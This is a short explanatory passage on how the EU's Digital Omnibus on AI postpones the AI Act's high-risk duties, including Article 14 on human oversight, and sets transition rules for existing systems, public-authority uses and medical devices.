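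The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The original date for the uses in Annex III was 2 August 2026.

Some tools may remain outside Article 14 even after those dates. If a system was on the market before the duties began, they apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit specific duties, including Article 14, where medical device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which.
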